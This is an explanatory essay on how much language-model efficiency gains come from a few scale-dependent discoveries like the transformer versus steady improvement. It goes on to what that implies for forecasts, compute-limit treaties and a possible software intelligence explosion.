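Some evidence also suggests that the match isn't simply the result of tuning. The latest revision widened the gap from 3.2x to 6.5x, and Gundlach and colleagues left data and tokenisers out of the total even though including them would have nearly closed the gap. The LSTM also fell further behind as the models grew, a result that doesn't depend on the target, although the experiment covered only a small range of compute.

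### What the shares measure

MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, says in a summary of the first version that the two scale-dependent changes "account for 91% of total efficiency gains" at the 2025 compute frontier. The summary doesn't mention that this is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The distinction matters because, in the first version, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 2,700x of the 6,930x total for 2023 to these changes, which is 89% on a logarithmic scale but only 39% by ordinary division. Their ICML abstract uses the clearer term "log-efficiency gains".

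Ordinary shares would be even more misleading, because they depend on the order of the changes. Suppose an LSTM needs 3,360 units of compute to reach some loss. If we introduce the transformer first, the requirement falls to about 10 units, so the transformer accounts for 99.7% of the saving. If we introduce it last, the other changes have already reduced the requirement to about 350 units, so the transformer accounts for only 10% of the saving. Its log share is 72% in both cases.

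Even log shares depend on the order in which we count the changes if gains vary with scale. The smaller, scale-independent changes make a training run behave as if it had 2.6 times more compute, and at that larger effective budget the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 1.4 times greater. Including this interaction would raise the total from 3,360x to about 4,600x. The smaller changes' share would be 11% if we credited the extra 1.4x to the transformer, or 15% if we credited it to the smaller changes. This choice matters much less than whether to count the corrected split as a separate event.

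Dividing credit between algorithms and compute is also hard. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They used Shapley values to divide differences in performance among scale, progress shared across the field and the advantages of particular companies, and attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. But nearly all recent language models are transformers, so if the transformer makes extra compute more useful, that benefit is counted as part of the effect of scale. A comparison with LSTMs would credit some of that benefit to an algorithm.

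A larger problem for the 88% is that Gundlach and colleagues chose in advance which changes to count. They tested well-known components and took other figures from the literature, so their total leaves out any improvement that nobody published or that they didn't include. The 88% is therefore a share of only the progress they measured. If the true total were 22,000x, the transformer and the corrected split would account for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale, the other measured changes for 10%, and unknown sources for 19%. If the true total were 93,000x, unknown sources would account for 29%.

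The reconstruction leaves part of the efficiency improvement unexplained, and the size of that part doesn't show whether it came from a few changes or many. Mixture-of-experts models could account for much of it if their gain is larger than 2x, and that gain may also grow with compute. Better data could account for more, perhaps through uneven improvements.

We also can't infer how often large changes occur from only two examples, one of which corrected an earlier mistake. One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, takes the 91% as a sign that software alone would improve slowly. Another draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because a third change of the same kind might have an effect nobody can predict.

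### Epoch AI's reservations

Epoch AI's essay on software progress supports part of the explanation. Anson Ho, the Epoch staff member who led the work on the eight-month estimate, now thinks almost all existing estimates were misleading because they attributed gains from scaling up a few algorithms, and from better data, to a steady supply of new algorithms.

However, Ho doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, especially one with such a long extrapolation. The first version's average rate of 2.23x a year is also far below his own guess of 10x, although that guess is for a later period and covers more kinds of progress.

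He also sees no clean way to compare the reconstructed rate with the older estimates. If transformers improve more with scale than LSTMs do, Ho and colleagues' formula may count some of the transformer's advantage as an effect of model and dataset size, and only the rest as progress over time. A direct comparison with an LSTM counts all of it as an effect of the transformer. The two rates could then differ even with perfect data.

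Recent progress is harder to explain with scale-dependent algorithms. Ho notes that models had become more capable over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. The advantage of these algorithms over an older reference algorithm grows with compute, so it should stop growing when compute is flat. He thinks better data more likely explains that year's progress, although he isn't sure that data and scale-dependence together can explain the full rate of progress.

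### Observations that would separate the two readings

The most direct test would be to train a larger LSTM. If the current curves continue, an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP should only match a 2017-style transformer trained with about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 70x. If the transformer's advantage instead stopped growing at the largest LSTM in the experiment, which used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, the gain would be only 13x and the matching transformer would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This run would use about a thousand times more compute than the largest LSTM so far, but less than a hundredth of the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023. The LSTM would need careful tuning, since training it badly would also make the transformer look better.

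That experiment could confirm that the transformer's gain grows, but not show how much progress came from other sources. To measure that, researchers could train a 2018 transformer recipe and a 2023 recipe with the best split at several budgets up to 10²² FLOP. If the few-events reading is right, the newer recipe should need only a few times less compute than the older one to perform as well, even at the largest budget. If efficiency improved by 2.83x a year regardless of scale, it should need about 180 times less. Using the same text for both recipes would isolate the effect of the algorithms, and a second set of runs with newer text would measure the gain from data.

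Smaller experiments suggest that efficiency improved neither through a few jumps alone nor at a steady rate. Patel and Han found that newer recipes and data together improved efficiency by about 15x between 2019 and 2025 at budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, whereas a constant halving time of eight months would have given about 500x. But 15x is still a substantial gain, and the nanoGPT speedrun produced a larger one without replacing the transformer. Progress clearly continued between the famous events, at least for small models. These experiments can't rule out later improvements that only become large at higher budgets.

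Researchers could also reuse the published models to fit a formula that includes the transformer, with its own scaling exponents, and the corrected split, and that assumes each was adopted gradually. They could then add a constant rate of progress to the formula to estimate how much steady improvement remains after accounting for those two changes. The selection problem that Whitfill describes would affect this fit too.

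A pause in the growth of pre-training budgets would provide another test. If the measured trend comes from one old discovery, progress relative to the LSTM should stop when budgets stop growing. If it comes from a flow of new methods, the loss reached with a fixed budget should keep falling. Researchers would have to compare pre-training loss on the same unseen text, because later training can raise exam scores even when pre-training hasn't improved.

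## What each reading implies for projecting a fixed halving time

Forecasters often multiply the expected growth in compute by a fixed rate of efficiency improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, combines better chips, larger spending and more efficient algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10x a year, or 100,000x over five years. This assumes that the rate of efficiency improvement doesn't depend on compute budgets. If much of the past improvement came from a few discoveries whose gains grew with budgets, the forecast could be badly wrong, especially if budgets stop growing.

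### Five years under each reading

If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves steadily every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 180 over the next five years (7.5 halvings). Ho and colleagues first put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, which gives a factor of 4,100 at the short end and 20 at the long end. Their later interval of 2 to 22 months gives factors from about a billion down to 7. A fixed halving time gives the same figures whether budgets grow, stagnate or shrink.

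Suppose researchers make no more discoveries, and measured progress comes only from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. On the fitted curves, this advantage doubles every 18 months if training compute grows 4.1x a year. It doubles every 37 months if compute grows 2x a year, and stops growing if compute is flat. The table shows the five-year gains.

| Source of progress | Compute grows 4.1x a year | Compute grows 2x a year | Compute stays flat |
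|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow of improvements, halving every 8 months | 180x | 180x | 180x |
| One past discovery, measured against an LSTM | 10x | 3.1x | 1x |
| One past discovery, measured against today's transformer | 1x | 1x | 1x |

Even the 10x in the second row is no extra progress for a forecaster who starts from today's models, because the transformer's scaling law already includes the benefit of its steeper slope. If compute grows 4.1x a year, it grows 1,160x in five years. On the fitted curve for a 2017-style transformer, this reduces the remaining loss to 53% of its current value. A forecaster who used the LSTM's curve would have to multiply the 1,160x by 10 to get the same 53%. Multiplying the compute growth by 180 and using the transformer's curve gives 34%, which is far too optimistic if there are no new methods.

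Researchers may make another discovery like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues identify two large changes between 2012 and 2023. If such changes arrive at random with a constant average rate, two in 11 years is consistent with a rate of about 0.2 to 6.6 per decade, at the 95% confidence level. The chance of seeing none in the next five years therefore ranges from 90% at the lowest rate to 4% at the highest. The second change, a corrected split of compute between model size and training data, fixed an earlier mistake. If only the transformer counts, the range would be 0.02 to 5 per decade.

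For example, suppose new changes arrive at the observed rate of two in 11 years, and each is equally likely to bring a gain of 4x, roughly like the corrected split, or 80x, roughly like the transformer in 2017. Over five years, there is then a 40% chance of no gain, a median gain of 4x, and about a 10% chance of more than 1,000x. The average on a logarithmic scale is 14x, equivalent to a halving every 16 months, but no outcome in this example lies between 4x and 16x. A forecast that gave only a single halving time would leave out this wide spread of possible gains.

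Smaller improvements would presumably continue in the meantime. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates about 1.6x a year with data and model size fixed, which gives 10x in five years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a much lower rate of 9% a year, or about 1.5x in five years. It gets this by taking the 2.6x gain from scale-independent changes in the first version of the ablation study and spreading it over 2012 to 2023. That rate is probably too low, because the ablations covered only a few well-known methods. Both rates are far below the steady trend of 2.8x a year.

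### Progress in other algorithms

Language models have a short history, so older fields can also help show how common jumps are. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at logic solvers, game programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years, and that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

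Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale of playing strength. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year.

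A smooth average can hide uneven progress. In competitions for logic solvers, overall performance improved by 5% to 15% a year, but gains on individual problems varied widely. Grace also warns that the choice of measure affects whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. If programmers repeatedly double a chess program's speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating grows linearly.

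These histories only weakly favour the incremental reading. Hardware improved throughout, so a discovery that became more useful on faster computers could also have produced a smooth curve. The fields Grace studied may also be atypical, because people tend to study problems where progress has been fast and easy to measure. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found great variation among families of algorithms, so an average across fields is a poor guide to any one of them.

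Image recognition is a closer comparison. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halved every nine months. Nine months is close to the language model figure, but the estimate's 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months.

### Estimates for the years since 2023

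If the eight-month trend has continued, newer models should show efficiency gains of about 2.8x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) both estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of test performance has fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead examines the cost of running models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives efficiency figures from the study of 809 models by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson. The table also includes Anson Ho's personal estimate from Epoch AI's essay.

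| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, among the most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median | Lowest known training compute for a given test score | 16x | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57x | 2 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's estimate) | All improvements in training software, including data and post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 3.6 months |
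| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3x | 7.6 months |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce"* | Progress shared across developers, 7.5x over the whole sample | about 2x | about 12 months |

The table's last gain is a rough conversion that assumes the sample covers about three years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with the problem that tests soon become too easy to distinguish new models. Its authors combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability minus the difficulty of the test, and fitted both on one scale, on which GPT-4 rates 1.60 and GPT-5 rates 2.65. They then related capability to training compute, F:

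capability = k × ln F + b

Here k determines how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe, and they average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

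The result depends heavily on which Llama models are used to set k. Llama 2 gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and nobody knows why they differ. The formula also gives every recipe the same k, so it assumes that improvements help equally at every scale. The paper acknowledges that the rate of progress could differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but it had too little data to test this. We therefore can't tell from the 6x figure whether recent progress came from new methods or from larger budgets making older methods more useful.

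MIRI uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The resulting rates of improvement range from 2x a year at one score to about 30,000x at another. Underestimating one model's compute can easily determine the trend, because the method always picks the lowest value.

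Epoch AI's essay gives an extreme example of how this approach can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Grok 4 may just have been an inefficient model. MIRI checked for this kind of distortion by removing models one at a time, and concluded that individual models weren't the main cause of the high rates it found.

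A direct comparison also suggests fast progress. MIRI's full post compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it is a mixture-of-experts model that reasons at length before answering, so it writes many more tokens and is more expensive to run. Part of its gain in training efficiency therefore comes from using more compute on each answer.

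The lower rates in the table don't directly contradict the higher ones, because the estimates measure different things. A developer who trains a small model on extra text may use more training compute but make the model cheaper to run. The estimate in *The Price of Progress* includes that benefit, while an estimate based on training compute would count the extra training as a loss of efficiency. The 2x estimate for shared progress leaves out advances that individual developers keep to themselves. The study behind that 2x estimate also finds that the compute needed for a given capability can differ by up to 61x between developers.

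The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. A rate of 2.8x fits this range and the wide intervals from the newer studies. Most of the newer studies' central estimates for training are higher. This may be because progress sped up, but these estimates also include better data and post-training, which the eight-month estimate mostly did not.

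### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability with less compute once some model has reached it. Frontier efficiency is how much the most capable models would improve with better methods and the same compute. Measuring it properly would require training a model with an old method at today's scale, which hardly anyone does, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

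Catch-up can be faster because developers can use the first model to write training text for later ones or to teach a smaller model through distillation. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute (not counting the teacher's). But if the best existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it won't by itself produce a more capable model with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Even without distillation, competitors can learn from a successful model that a capability is possible, and often how to reach it.

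MIRI argues that catch-up estimates should include distilled models, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out known distilled models to measure how a model's own training compute relates to its capability. Both choices suit their purposes, but developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments that MIRI's figures overstate even the rate of catch-up, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the tests and because reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when they run. But he agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up, and his forecast was close to MIRI's. Both forecasts started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah expected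 a model trained with about 13 times less compute to match its score within a year. MIRI expected 20 times less, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The forecast period ended in September 2026, but checking the forecasts requires scores on the same set of tests, and MIRI had expected the index to change.

### Reasoning training as a new jump

The strongest recent candidate for a jump is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and then adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that this improved early reasoning models' results on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about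 as much as 10x more pre-training compute would have.

A sudden 10x gain is too small to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' test, whether compute requirements had been halving every eight months or every 18. The 10x also doesn't include the extra compute needed to generate longer answers. That extra compute may hardly matter to someone who asks a model a few difficult questions, but for a company that answers millions of simple ones, it could exceed the compute saved in training.

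It isn't clear whether reasoning training caused a visible break in the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the estimated break came several months before the first of these models, and the paper's method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none. Larger budgets could also explain the faster rise, since the break is in capability, not efficiency.

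James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale, though nobody has published a formula for it. He points out that a model must solve some problems before training has any successes to reinforce. Several studies also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. If Tillman is right, this one discovery could produce years of apparently steady progress as developers apply it to larger models, much as the transformer may have done.

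Ho observes that models improved during a year when training compute grew little. This is evidence against the most pessimistic projection in the first table, in which progress comes only from old discoveries and larger budgets. Ho credits better data, and reasoning training may also have contributed. Some growth in compute may be hidden too, because developers publish little about how much they use after pre-training. MIRI believes post-training compute was under 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in its sample, but notes that Grok 4 used much more.

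### Limits on the size of training runs

The rate of progress matters for proposals to limit training compute. One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought's notes quote the treaty's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3x a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit could match the capability of a run that originally took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by then to keep capability at the level the treaty first allowed.

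If progress at a fixed scale is only 1.6x a year, a limit of about 10²³ FLOP would be enough. If nearly all progress depends on larger budgets, governments would barely have to lower the limit. Tillman therefore sees a weaker case for the treaty's most controversial measure, a ban on research into better algorithms. A limit on compute would already prevent developers from using many of those algorithms effectively.

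*The Closing Window* (2026) is more pessimistic about such limits. It gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for algorithmic progress and warns that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics chip.

The top of this range can't plausibly continue for long. At 60x a year, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would fall to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP after five years. That is slightly less than Gundlach and colleagues used to train each of the tiny 3.6-million-parameter models in their ablations. A catch-up rate measured over two years, while developers were learning to distil large models and train them to reason, isn't a reasonable basis for a five-year projection.

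Catch-up is still the more relevant measure for deciding how quickly to lower a compute limit, because developers could keep distilling existing large models. The limit would restrict developers from training more capable teacher models, but it wouldn't stop others from matching the current ones with less compute.

In Tillman's account, another proposal, *AI 2040*, would do almost the opposite by letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Tillman doubts that this would work if the most important improvements are scale-dependent. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, he suggests, even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x, so researchers could hardly overlook it. Larger runs make such discoveries easier to notice and may also reveal methods that have no advantage at today's scale.

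### Large and small developers

If gains grow with compute, developers with the largest budgets benefit most from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20 for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a factor of thousands at the frontier. Large developers may also find new methods first, because an improvement that looks modest in a small experiment could be very large in a bigger one.

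Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, makes a similar argument from experiments he ran with Sanderson and colleagues. He thinks export controls on advanced chips would slow the discovery of major new methods as well as their use. One of his examples is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained under such controls. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's methods greatly reduced the compute it needed, but Josephson says the most important of them work best at large scale.

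Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that developers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer groups could afford frontier training runs. Josephson replied that what large laboratories call a small experiment may now use hundreds of advanced chips, more compute than most independent researchers can get. Such experiments could be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain without a full run.

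Small experiments can mislead in the other direction too. Epoch AI's essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large. Careful filtering of training data may be an example, since its benefit seems to shrink as models grow.

Small developers have an advantage when catching up because they can distil larger models and copy published methods without paying for the failed experiments that came first. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that better algorithms make capabilities below the frontier cheaper for everyone, including people who want to misuse them. Scale-dependent methods can therefore widen the gap at the frontier while the cost of last year's capabilities keeps falling.

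### Progress with compute held fixed

The disagreement about fixed halving times also affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Forecasters often describe the conditions for this scenario with a parameter r, which measures the returns to research. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency also doubles when r = 1.

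Let E be the total research effort so far. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the amount they do each year is proportional to software efficiency, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. In suitable units:

dE/dt = E^r

Dividing both sides by E gives a growth rate of E^(r−1). The rate rises over time if r is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r include values above and below 1 and are very uncertain.

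Some of these estimates assume that efficiency improved by 3x a year. If the true rate is 10x, as Ho believes, and researchers' effort grew as previously assumed, r should be about 2.1 times as high (ln 10/ln 3). But some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs, which would not grow much during a software explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast with training compute fixed. That would halve r and could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

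These two corrections almost cancel, since 2.1 × 0.5 is about 1.05, but neither is well measured. The factor of 0.5 is close to the ratio of Forethought's seven-month halving time to its 13-month one, but the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the transformer. Without the transformer, the halving time is 5.8 years, which would reduce r to about a tenth of its original value instead of half. A forecaster who uses the 13-month figure therefore assumes that researchers with fixed compute would make discoveries as important as the transformer at about the same rate as before.

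Tillman thinks scale-dependence could make fast progress with fixed compute either less or more likely. It is less likely if the future resembles the past, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline figures suggest. But scale-dependence also gives less reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Each increase in compute may make a new set of improvements available, and there is no strong reason to expect these sets to be similar in size. If a software explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, AI researchers might find many algorithms that would have had no advantage at 10²⁷.

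He suggests, by analogy with brains, that there may be more room for improvement at larger scales. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, but people can do many calculations that no other primate can.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a simple model in which better algorithms eventually stop raising capability if compute is fixed, however fast they improve. Capability is the product of training compute and algorithm quality, but any quality above the amount of compute has no effect. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 50 to 100 would double capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further would add nothing until compute also grew.

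The same work suggests why this might be too pessimistic. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale. They could then achieve more than past experience suggests, although nobody has tested how many such improvements they would find.

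Better data might also allow progress without larger training runs. Ho suggests that AI systems might improve quickly just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. But such gains may become harder once training data surpasses the work of human experts. According to Forethought, developers today mostly extract knowledge that people already have, whereas later AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. Forethought expects this to slow a software explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

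Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the evidence, mainly because of the need for training compute. If AI systems did automate AI research, he would still put about a 15% chance on something like a 100,000x gain in software efficiency in a single year.
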